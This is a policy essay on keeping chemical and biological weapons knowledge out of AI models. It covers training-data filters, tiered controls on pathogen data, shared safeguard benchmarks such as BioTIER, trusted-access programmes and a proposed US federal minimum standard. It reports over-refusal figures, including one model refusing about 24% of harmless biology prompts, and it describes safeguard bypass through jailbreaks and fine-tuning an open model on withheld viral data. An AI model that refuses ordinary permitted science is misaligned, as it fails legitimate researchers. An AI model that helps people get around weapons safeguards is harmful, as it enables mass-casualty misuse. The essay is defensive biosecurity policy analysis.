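The names of most dangerous agents are already public, so a standard could publish its broad categories at little risk. The risk grows as the standard gives more detail, such as which techniques matter most and which documents explain them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave a similar warning about unlearning and refusals in biological models, since both require someone to compile the information the model should not give out. A filter standard would therefore probably need a public scope and a confidential annex with the detailed criteria, example documents and test set.

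A government institute such as CAISI or UK AISI could hold the annex, since its staff can work with classified information. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Pannu said that CAISI has security and intelligence access that developers lack. But foreign developers might not trust an American or British agency, or might not get access to the annex. The Frontier Model Forum already has a scheme for sharing secrets within a trusted network, but if it held the test set, the industry would control its own test. A scientific body would be more neutral. *Beyond sequence similarity* suggests that the new Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium could write the rules for checking DNA orders, but a filter standard would also need experts on chemicals and ordinary text. It may be best for scientists to draft the annex and a government institute to hold it.

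A classifier that filters weapons data out of training sets is harder to keep secret once developers start using it. Anyone with a copy could run it over the public web and keep whatever it flagged. A more accurate classifier would be a better search tool for an attacker, because less of what it flagged would be harmless.

The holder could keep the classifier on its own servers and use it to check documents that developers submit. Developers would then have to send an outside body billions of documents, some licensed or confidential. The holder would also have to decide whom to serve. The forum post's author wanted the open-source community to adopt the filter too, and open-weight models need it most. But giving more people access to the classifier makes it harder to keep from an attacker.

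### Controlling data before developers can collect it

Filtering hazardous documents out of a model's training data does not stop other people from finding them. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out sequences from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, but published the model's weights. Several weeks later, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, outsiders fine-tuned the model on data that included viral sequences.

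*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling such data before AI developers can obtain it. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where geneticists drew up safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues tried to specify those controls.

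The proposal is mainly about specialised biological models, which learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude aren't the concern, so the data controls would not replace filtering the text that chatbots learn from. But the two kinds of model are converging, and general-purpose models can already design proteins.

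The framework has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank data by what a model could learn from it. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
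| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans more transmissible, more virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use | Secure research environment, decoy records |
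| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening | Secure research environment, facial recognition, full record of the data's origin |

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Pannu described BDL-1 as requiring little more than an account and a check that the user is a legitimate researcher. The measures at higher levels are meant to catch misuse by people who already have access. A watermark is a hidden identifier that lets officials trace a leaked dataset to its source. A decoy is a fake record that no legitimate project should need, so anyone who opens it attracts attention.

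Some of these tools aren't ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden from the people who work with it. Identifying users by how they type takes months of observation.

The levels also assume that measurements of what a virus does will be more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this because cells and organisms are too complicated for anyone to predict a virus's behaviour reliably from its genome. But they point out that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses reproduce and survive. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels will need revision. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, also supports tiered access, but considers it an open question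 whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a broader set of data.

### Trusted research environments

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave it. OpenSAFELY already lets approved researchers in England analyse health records this way, and the United States built a similar system for COVID-19 data. Such systems usually follow rules known as the Five Safes, which cover the people, projects, data, computing environment and outputs.

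Outputs are harder to check when researchers use secure data to train AI. A medical researcher usually exports a table of statistics, which a reviewer can check for details that identify a patient. An AI researcher wants to export a trained model, whose parameters may hold much of what the secure data contained. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid researchers to export the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Pannu made the same point in the interview, arguing that publishing such a model would defeat the purpose of securing the data.

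Training an AI model also takes far more computing power than most medical statistics. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the health systems have not shown that the approach works for large AI training runs. They want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, and user fees would help keep it running. Pannu would let universities and research collaborations build the environments to government standards, because many scientists have been unhappy with the ones governments set up.

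A secure platform could also make research easier. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) argues that American biological data sits in separate, incompatible systems that hold back both science and security. Judd proposes managed access as part of the remedy. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* also describes standardising and curating datasets as a persistent challenge. If the platform held better-organised data than the open internet, scientists would have a reason besides security to use it.

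### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules for assigning new data to a level based on the pathogen's family, the characteristics an experiment measures and the quantity of data. It would revise the rules regularly as AI and laboratory methods change.

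The proposal follows four principles, each of which responds to a weakness in earlier American rules on research:

- **Clear rules.** Scientists should be able to apply the rules without making difficult judgements. Existing policies on dangerous research ask them what they can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, and different people answer differently.
- **A neutral enforcer.** The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has overseen much of the research that it also pays for, and has left many decisions to committees at the institutions that do the work.
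- **Deadlines and appeals.** NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have found some refusals arbitrary and hard to challenge.
- **Coverage of everyone.** Many existing rules bind only laboratories that take government money, so private companies can ignore them.

A lead scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board or its delegates would directly review the most worrying kinds of experiment. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues do not specify the deadline, but a scientist would probably accept a one-week wait much more readily than a six-month one.

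The draft levels don't yet meet the first principle. Each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something dangerous, the same wording the authors criticise in older rules. They accept that the Board would have to replace it with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Using institutional committees is also hard to reconcile with neutral enforcement, since a university has an interest in letting its own projects proceed. Appeals wouldn't correct this, because a scientist has no reason to appeal against a lenient decision. The Board would therefore need to spot-check the committees' approvals.

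Congress may take years to act, or may never act. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could start by attaching similar rules to its grants, though these would not cover the private sector. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed both routes and the case for American leadership, given that the United States generates most of the data in the higher levels. A domestic rule would therefore address much of the problem, but only until laboratories elsewhere produced and published the same data.

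### Why the rules would cover only new data

Once data is public, anyone may have a copy. Pannu said in the interview that removing existing data from the internet would be impossible and probably not worth the effort. The smallpox genome has long been public, and a single American repository holds more than 40 petabytes of genetic sequences.

She also described a case from 2012 that shows why the decision has to come early. Two research groups had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The journals alerted the US government when they received the manuscripts, which already listed the mutations. By then, officials could only try to suppress finished work, and both papers eventually appeared in full. If someone had classified the data before the experiments began, the researchers would have known from the start who could see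 it.

Pannu expects the most valuable datasets to be ones nobody has created yet. She pointed to large new investments, including the US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on scientific data, and the OpenAI Foundation's commitment to spend billions on datasets. Few groups can measure what viruses do, because the work is expensive and requires a laboratory and expert staff, so controls at the point where the data is created would affect few people. She guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top two levels would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer. Nobody has done a count, though, and it is especially hard to find out what private laboratories are doing.

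Exempting old data from the restrictions is sensible for practical reasons, but it limits their benefit. Viral sequences fall under BDL-1, and many are already public, so restricting new ones will achieve little if a model can learn the same patterns from the old ones. The case is much stronger for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where less of the important data exists. The shared filter still has to catch dangerous material that is already public, and a careful developer can apply it to both old and new documents.

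### Objections from open science and free expression

Biologists have good reasons to share data openly. Other scientists can then check the results, build on them and combine datasets without asking permission. *From capability uplift to capability governance* calls open data a powerful driver of science and warns that overly broad restrictions could slow the response to an outbreak.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies that worry to January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

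*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a companion article to the proposal, had already addressed the problem by recommending expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak. The critic, who otherwise admires the proposal, replied that such a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the virus was, and perhaps before the panel had met.

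An automatic exception would work faster. The rules could lift restrictions on data about a virus as soon as a health authority confirmed that it was spreading between people, and leave the panel to decide whether to restore them for later data. But nobody could recall the data released in the meantime, which would concern a virus known to spread between people. This risk seems acceptable early in an epidemic, when vaccine designers need the data urgently and an attacker would gain little by releasing a virus that is already circulating.

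Secrecy also makes models harder to judge because, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out, outsiders who can't see a dataset can't easily tell what a model trained on it might be able to do. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that secure environments could record each model's origins and require safety tests before it leaves. This would inform regulators and approved researchers, but other scientists would still have to trust what they report.

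A law that stops scientists from publishing their own results also restricts speech, and American courts rarely let the government block publication in advance. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that governments should hesitate to restrict access to data because free expression is important. They propose narrow rules, quick decisions and a right of appeal, which make abuse less likely but don't settle whether a court would uphold the law. Covering everyone is the proposal's main advantage over existing policy, but it is also the part most open to legal challenge, because the government has more freedom to set conditions on its own grants than to restrict private scientists it doesn't fund.

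One argument for restricting some data is that science is not completely open now. Scientists already limit access to patients' genetic data, and federal guidance quoted in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) calls for openness consistent with the protection of sensitive data. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* favours tiered access, with a record of users, over blanket restrictions. It cites the 2005 publication of the 1918 influenza genome as a landmark example of the tension between openness and protection. Bloomfield and colleagues add that data controls could protect open-weight models, since developers can worry less about releasing a filtered model if outsiders can't easily obtain the data to retrain it.

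The objections are strong enough to rule out broad controls, but much weaker against the narrow ones proposed. A virologist who has to apply for a dataset loses some time, and may lose a lot if the committee is slow. Most other biologists would notice little difference, provided the Board didn't add to its list after every scare.

### What a chemical counterpart would need

All the restricted levels concern viruses. Data on the bacterium that causes anthrax would stay at BDL-0, and chemical weapons fall outside the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also limited its 2024 recommendations to biology, although the government had asked about chemical models too.

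A chemical version of Bloomfield and colleagues' levels would first need a list of the abilities to prevent. These would likely include predicting which new molecules would be extremely poisonous to humans and planning how to make them without controlled precursors. Researchers would then have to train chemistry models with and without particular kinds of data to see which kinds produce those abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues could draw on similar experiments with viral data, and they still call their levels preliminary.

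Dual use would be at least as difficult a problem in chemistry as in biology. Drug companies measure toxicity to reject dangerous compounds, and regulators require similar measurements for pesticides. Restricting toxicity data in general would make medicines and farming less safe. The restricted levels would have to be much narrower, perhaps covering only data that links extreme toxicity in humans to the physical properties that a weapon needs.

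A rule for new data would also achieve less in chemistry. German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and British chemists discovered the first of the V-series nerve agents in the 1950s, so much of the relevant science has been in print for decades. For known agents, a shared filter would probably do more than data controls, which would matter mainly for novel ones. Knowledge of how to produce chemicals in quantity is a partial exception, because companies already keep much of it as a trade secret. A chemical board could ask them to keep the most sensitive part out of AI training as well, and it would need industrial chemists and toxicologists as members to identify that part.

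The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition would be more useful to a board that reviews requests for data than to a filter. The board can ask who wants the data, for what project and in what quantity, and refuse if the answers don't fit a permitted purpose.

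## The case for common safeguard tests and vetted users

Filtering a model's training data takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model, including toxicologists who need it to treat poisoned patients. Developers could instead leave the knowledge in, prove on common tests that their safeguards work, and limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users.

This approach also works better when a model can infer dangerous information that its training data doesn't contain. Filtering can only remove existing documents, but a classifier that checks the finished answer can block it regardless of how the model produced it.

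But outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards work. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model. That figure means little unless readers know which requests Meta tested and how many harmless questions the model also refused. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post comparing four companies, said that Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its biological safeguards and that xAI had mentioned "filters" without describing them.

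SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes what can happen when a government has no agreed test to consult. After Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable, officials feared users would bypass its safeguards against cyberattacks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions. SecureBio expects improvising to be more dangerous in biology, where risky abilities are harder to measure.

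### What a block rate leaves out

Suppose two developers each report that their safeguards block 95% of dangerous biology requests. Each developer tested its own chat app, and both figures are accurate. Each also sells its model through a cloud company, but only one runs its classifiers there.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked in the app | 95% | 95% |
| Dangerous requests blocked through the cloud company | 40% | 95% |
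| Harmless biology questions wrongly refused in the app | 2% | 20% |
| Wrongful refusals per million harmless questions | 20,000 | 200,000 |

An attacker with 20 dangerous questions would get about one answer from either app, but about 12 from Developer A's model through the cloud company. If 90% of dangerous requests went through the app, Developer A's overall block rate would still be 89.5%, so the average would conceal the weaker route that a determined attacker would look for.

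Developer B has no such gap, but it refuses one in five harmless questions. A standard that required only a 95% block rate in the app would miss both problems and pass both developers.

### GovAI's proposal

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* in June 2026. Its seven recommendations, grouped under four principles, would expose such differences.

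Its first two recommendations would make it possible to compare companies. Developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. They would also report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass, which matters much more if the model is highly capable. When SecureBio tests a model before release, it already asks the developer for one version as close as possible to what customers will use and another without safety filters or safety training.

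The third recommendation is to judge safeguards for each major deployment rather than once per model, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms or to different customers. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. A single verdict on that model would be misleading, because safeguards that suit a few dozen vetted laboratories could be dangerously weak for the general public. A deployment can also change while the model stays the same, for instance when a developer adds a cloud partner or switches off a classifier.

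Two further recommendations concern updating safeguards. Developers would specify how their requirements rise as a model gives more uplift within a single capability tier, and report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. Differences within a tier matter because the tiers in company frameworks are broad. OpenAI, for example, places both the cheapest GPT-5.6 model and the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra at High.

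The last two recommendations protect legitimate science. As models become more capable, developers would give vetted researchers trusted access. If they relax a model's restrictions for those researchers, they would add other oversight to compensate.

GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly examine the safeguards on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It therefore outlines the questions an evaluator would have to answer about the whole set of protections, and sketches how to combine the answers into "safeguard levels". An evaluator could then judge whether a deployment protects well enough against a particular kind of attacker. For example, protections that stop a lone novice may not stop a well-funded team that can open hundreds of accounts and spend months looking for a jailbreak.

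Test results for separate safeguards are hard to combine fairly. If refusal training alone stops 80% of dangerous requests and a classifier alone stops 90%, together they stop 98% only if their mistakes are independent, and the same disguise may fool both. If there are several routes to a model, the safeguards on one don't protect the others, so the weakest route should set the level. An evaluator would therefore have to attack the whole deployment, since combining scores for the individual parts could overstate its protection. GovAI's levels are still a sketch, and its proposal covers only biology.

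### A test that counts both kinds of mistake

GovAI's plan depends on good shared benchmarks, and SecureBio has built one that could be used. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts, divided into three sets, that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand and checked in three rounds of review.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow group of the highest-risk topics | Nobody, except specially vetted biosecurity evaluators |
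| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three smaller models judged by majority vote whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. Each test was a single prompt with no follow-up questions, and the judges counted an answer even if it was wrong or incomplete. The scores therefore measure which requests a model will answer, and may overstate how much useful help it could give.

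The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts in the two restricted sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it also refused almost 24% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98% of them. Anthropic's wrongful refusals were concentrated in questions close to the boundary between harmless and restricted material, so an ordinary biology student would meet them less often than the figure suggests. They are still a real problem for people who work near that boundary, such as biosafety officers.

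Developers can make a model answer fewer restricted requests without making it refuse more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted sets rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate on the harmless set moved by no more than about two percentage points. Google had added blocks outside the model. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the restricted sets fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. A certificate issued in May would have been badly out of date by July for three of the four models.

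Marshall and colleagues also found that the four most cautious models, which each refused more than 94% of the restricted prompts overall, answered up to 83% of the prompts on one theme. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. The overall scores don't show this gap, which is good evidence for GovAI's request to report each category of risk separately.

BioTIER scores should also be interpreted differently for each deployment. A public chatbot should refuse all 398 restricted prompts, but a service for verified researchers should refuse only the 249 in the highest-risk set, or 63% of the total. A score of 63% could therefore be perfect for a model serving a vetted virology laboratory, even though it would be poor for a public chatbot.

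### What developers would have to disclose

Safeguards need to match what the model can do, so readers also need to be able to judge the developer's tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting those tests in the documents companies publish with new models. They wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and used CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, as one precedent.

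STREAM covers benchmarks in both chemistry and biology, and its checklist has 28 items in six groups:

- **Relevance:** which threat the test relates to, what scores would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question.
- **Construction:** how many questions there are, what type they are, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to draw out its full abilities.
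- **Performance:** typical and best scores, the uncertainty in them, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or why a comparison with them wouldn't be suitable.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, what it expects from models in the near future, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

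The item about safeguards prevents the common mistake of reading refusals as a lack of capability. If a model refuses half the questions on a test, its score falls and it looks less capable than it would be after a jailbreak.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave them out if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that party. The standard covers only how well a developer reports its tests, so a developer could describe a poor test in full and score well.

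*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist in October 2025 to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted 23 criteria, because some items are alternatives, such as human or automated grading. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would disprove the report's conclusions.

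Individual tests scored lower than that combined result. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The companies could improve by copying one another, as they could with their safety frameworks.

Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio recommends a harder version, though it published that recommendation after OpenAI's report. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini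 had beaten them on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

The three people who wrote the comparison had all helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, but they invited the companies to challenge their judgements. The reports they chose were published before the standard existed. Those reports were unusually detailed for the time, so other companies' reports would probably have scored lower. Chemistry was almost absent, with only one benchmark labelled as having a chemical part.

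### What vetted users get

OpenAI and Anthropic already run trusted-access programmes for scientists. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for its mainline models, and its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two further tiers for a family of specialised models. Researchers can apply for advanced biology capabilities through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

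| Programme | Who qualifies | What they can use | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verified identity and a research purpose that fits their mission | Mainline models, for the biology research in their application | Insider-risk controls, notice of misuse within 24 hours |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations that OpenAI approves for this tier | A GPT-5.5 version, for everyday scientific work | Its own safeguards, stricter monitoring than Research |
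| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass an additional review | GPT-6 and GPT-5.5 versions, for frontier biology | Its own safeguards, access for approved users only |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic normally keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring |

OpenAI's mainline programme moves part of the monitoring to the customer. A laboratory has to name someone who will watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. It also confirms that it has ways to report misconduct and that it reviews who has access. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time and suspend access without a refund. However, the laboratory declares most of this information on a form, so how well the arrangement works depends on how often OpenAI checks.

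Users of GPT-Rosalind are not allowed to give outsiders access, for example by building the model into a product. Anthropic's experience suggests why. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. A developer that sees only the platform's account can't tell those users apart. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) noted some scepticism about Anthropic's findings, but developers face this problem whatever those users intended.

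Anthropic developed its programme with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August 2026 that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to keep using the Opus models until the programme opened more widely. A programme for life scientists may not help an industrial chemist who works on pesticides or solvents, so a common standard would need a separate route for chemistry.

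Google DeepMind has vetted the users of some specialised models. Academics have had to apply for the parameters of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They could use the parameters only for non-commercial work, a condition that protects Google's commercial interests at least as much as public safety. Approval doesn't give them access to anything extra in the general-purpose Gemini models.

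Vetting matters even more for specialised biological models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request, and calls access control the most consequential safeguard for them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter user checks for riskier tools. The same principle would suit a chatbot with several levels of access.

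### How quickly the tests go out of date

A fixed set of prompts becomes a less useful test once developers know it. SecureBio offers BioTIER to developers so that they can test models before release, but this access also lets them tune a model to those 542 prompts without making it safer in general. Whoever runs a common standard would need to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

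As with tests of data filters, small batches give imprecise results. An inspector who used only 100 new prompts couldn't confidently distinguish a developer that meets a 95% minimum from one that falls slightly short. The inspector could use several hundred prompts, and repeat some old ones to show whether a change in the score came from the model or the test.

BioTIER also leaves out much of what a determined attacker would try. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists jailbreaks, other languages and chemical weapons among its planned additions. Until BioTIER covers these, a standard should treat a high score as proof only that a model refuses direct requests about biology.

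Tests go out of date, which is a reason for the standard to require testing but leave the prompts to a body that can change them quickly. Even an old test would have detected the recent drops in GPT-5.5's and Grok 4.20's scores.

### What published scores give away

SecureBio publishes its refusal scores on a public tracker, where an attacker could look up the most permissive model. The attacker would probably gain little, because anyone can find a permissive model by trying a few. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and the best combination of six models answered only 388.

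Scores for each category are more sensitive, since they show where a careful developer's safeguards are weak. Marshall and colleagues withheld the name of the theme that most models answered, and the results by category that GovAI requests need a similar precaution. Developers could publish their overall rates and give the breakdown to a government institute, which would confirm that no category fell below the minimum. The public would lose some detail but could still compare companies.

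Protecting only closed models also has limits. The best open-weight model refused 47.1% of the restricted prompts, and SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. Even a good score would offer little assurance about an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals.

### Whom vetting leaves out

A large drug company already has security staff, background checks and a legal department to complete OpenAI's form. A start-up with five employees may have to create those controls first. University laboratories without an OpenAI enterprise agreement can apply for GPT-Rosalind through a separate academic plan, but only in the United States. Eligible organisations in other countries have been able to apply since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Independent researchers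 have no obvious way to apply. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some people doing beneficial work.

Developers could reduce the unfairness by asking for less proof where the risk is lower. Confirmation from a supervisor or professional body might be enough for BioTIER's middle set, and developers could keep the full review of an organisation's security for the most capable models. Researchers without an institution could work through an accredited laboratory that takes responsibility for them.

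SecureBio wants a unified national system to replace each company's own rules. A laboratory could then prove its legitimacy once, which would help small laboratories most because repeated applications burden them most. However, a mistaken rejection would shut a scientist out of every model, so the system would need a quick appeals process. It would also have to accept checks by trusted bodies abroad, or scientists in countries without their own system would have only the public versions of the models.

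Most biologists should never need vetting, because their questions belong in BioTIER's open set. A limit on wrongful refusals would help more of them than a larger access programme, since a student who gets an answer to a harmless question has no reason to apply.

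## The case for a minimum standard set by government

Shared tests can show which developers protect their models poorly, but no developer has to take them or act on the results. GovAI can only recommend shared benchmarks, and a company that does poorly on SecureBio's public tracker can ignore the result. A government can require every developer that does business in its territory to meet the same standard.

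The fullest proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. It sets out a US federal law under which the government would write the minimum standard, check that developers met it and penalise those that didn't.

### Promises that a developer can rewrite

A company that sets its own limits can also loosen them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back models that lacked the required safeguards, and it needed no regulator's permission to do so. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers retreated from or worked around its safety commitments in the two years before it was published. It doesn't list the cases, and some of the changes may have been sensible corrections, but no outside standard limited how far the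 companies could go.

Anthropic argues that a careful developer falls behind its competitors if it stops alone. This supports a government standard because a law would bind those competitors too, at least the ones the law could reach.

Governments also know more than companies about weapons. British government scientists have studied chemical weapons at Porton Down since 1916, and intelligence agencies know something about where real attackers have failed. A developer's staff may not be able to tell whether a model's answer would have solved a problem that stopped an earlier weapons programme. Officials with access to classified records are more likely to be able to tell, and they could set a threshold based on what they know without publishing the reason.

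### Compliance and adequacy

American states have so far required developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. ARI's main criticism is that a framework can be public and honest but still too weak. ARI therefore distinguishes compliance, where a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy, where the framework meets a minimum standard set by the government.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test each new model with 50 exam questions about nerve agents, and to add stronger safeguards if the model answers more than 48 correctly. A model gets 45 right, so the company releases it without them. An auditor who checked only whether the company followed its framework would find nothing wrong, but an examiner who judged whether the framework was adequate would ask why 45 correct answers are reassuring, and why the test omits questions about obtaining precursors or producing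 a large quantity.

Suppose a rival promises a dozen demanding laboratory tests and finishes one of them three days late. The compliance auditor would report a deviation, even though the rival tested its model far more thoroughly. If the law requires companies only to follow their own frameworks, their lawyers have good reason to advise them to promise little and to use vague wording. Requiring companies to publish frameworks could then make the frameworks weaker over time, unless the government also sets a minimum.

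Under ARI's blueprint, the government could eventually delegate compliance checks but would always have to judge adequacy itself. ARI regards compliance as a technical question of whether a fixed text has been followed. Judging adequacy involves deciding how much risk the public should bear, and that decision shapes the next set of rules.

### Whom ARI's blueprint would cover

The law would apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations (arithmetical steps) and that has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI intends this to cover only a handful of wealthy companies, and a university or start-up would have to outspend most of the industry to be included.

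The rules would also apply to models that a company uses only internally. This matters for weapons knowledge because the most capable model is often still unreleased, and a dishonest employee or a thief could misuse it before the developer had added safeguards.

Every framework would have to cover five areas of risk, the first of which is chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. For each area the developer would have to set out:

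- how it tests for the danger, and why those tests are sufficient;
- the thresholds at which it must respond, expressed as test results or as something the model does;
- the point at which it notifies the federal authorities.

The framework would also need to include the conditions for stopping development or release, and the company would have to name an officer responsible for it. The regulator would publish all the frameworks in one catalogue.

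ARI's rule on thresholds would change current practice by requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to define their thresholds as results that an examiner could check. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI's High threshold refers to "meaningful" help for novices. The companies might choose poor measures at first, but outsiders could criticise those more easily than an undefined word.

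However, the blueprint contains no separate requirements for chemical weapons. A developer could address the heading with ten pages about viruses and one paragraph about poisons. The regulator would need to ask for separate tests and thresholds for each type of weapon, or the bias towards biology in today's frameworks would carry over into law.

### A minimum that can't fall

The regulator would review the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, though ARI doesn't specify its length. It would draw on developers' commitments and research, technical analysis from CAISI, independent studies and its own examiners' findings. Companies would contribute evidence but have no vote.

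The regulator would base the minimum standard on the industry's best safeguard, not its average practice. If one developer showed that it could block 97% of dangerous biology requests while refusing only 2% of harmless ones, the regulator could require every developer to come close to those figures in the next cycle. Voluntary frameworks have not made the best safeguard a common requirement.

A minimum standard that rises as developers improve could also discourage them from revealing what they can do. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the Soviet Union, for example, factory managers held back output because a good year brought a higher target for the next one. A developer with excellent safeguards might welcome a higher minimum, since its rivals would have to pay to catch up, but one with average safeguards would have a reason to hide an improvement. Examiners would therefore need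 to see a company's internal results as well as its published ones.

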